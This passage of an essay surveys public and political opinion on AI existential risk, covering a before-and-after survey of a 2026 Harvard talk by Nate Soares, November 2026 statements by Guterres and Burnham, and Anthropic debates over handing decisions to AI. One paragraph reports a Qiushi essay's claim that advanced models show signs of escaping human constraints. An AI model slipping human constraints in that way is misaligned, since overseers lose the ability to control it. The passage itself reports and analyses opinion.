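On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

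Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 people didn't change their answer.

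Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive, but two people are far too few to support an explanation.

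The audience was not representative of the general public, since people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already interested. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. At that point, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters with the same wording, 70 per cent agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40 per cent did.

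The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People may have given higher answers because they had just listened to him for an hour, and nobody checked whether the change lasted even a week. A sceptic's talk might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. The result does suggest that people new to the subject change their views easily, which is a reason to be careful with national polls that explain superintelligence to respondents before asking their opinion.

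### November 2026

Politicians had begun to talk about superintelligence in public by the end of 2026. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, much as in Good's intelligence explosion. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law,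 so his appeal placed no new duties on companies in Britain.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, but it took seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel of 2009 had doubted.

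AI company leaders argued about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent machines. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

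Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. The distinction is useful, but many decisions fall between the two, such as which patients get a hospital's last intensive-care beds.

Uploading has had no comparable response. The closest precedent is much older and comes from Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics in the early 2000s. He condemned technologies for transforming human beings and openly appealed to disgust, which he called the "wisdom of repugnance". Laakasuo and his colleagues see their results as evidence that many people share this reaction.

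The public might well support restrictions. In the 2021 *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 63 per cent of Americans supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 65 per cent supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. But no company can upload anybody, and the typical neuroscientist thinks human emulation is many decades away. A politician who took up the subject would also have to explain it first, because the public is hardly aware that academics are debating it, according to Thornton in The Conversation's *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible*.

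### Scientists, products or the news

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the risks of AI, 58 per cent of Americans already supported a ban on developing sentient AI, according to the Sentience Institute. By 2023 the figure was 62 per cent. These figures are about sentience, not superintelligence, but the small rise suggests that the public was already wary when the scientists' warnings reached it. The rise itself can't be credited to the scientists, because millions of people started using ChatGPT during the same period.

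Using AI tools doesn't seem to make people oppose them. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 39 per cent of daily users supported unrestricted development, which made them one of the most permissive groups. People who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed were more likely than others to know little about AI. People who already like AI probably use it more, so these figures don't show what would happen if a worried person started using it every day. The growing fear for jobs could come from using AI at work or from reading about layoffs.

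News is the hardest influence to measure. The institute's respondents named social media and traditional news among their main sources of information about AI, and university researchers among the people they trusted most on its safety. If people mostly hear from scientists through the news, a poll can't easily separate the influence of scientists from that of the news. Millions of people saw the claim in March 2026 that a company had uploaded a fly, but no survey measured opinion on uploading both before and after it.

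All of these polls also came before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, the autumn's mathematical proofs and the political statements of November, so they can't show whether Burnham and Guterres were responding to a shift in public opinion, trying to cause one, or listening to scientists directly. Repeating the 2025 questions word for word would show whether opinion has changed since. To find out why, pollsters would have to follow the same people over time and ask what they had read and which AI tools they had used.
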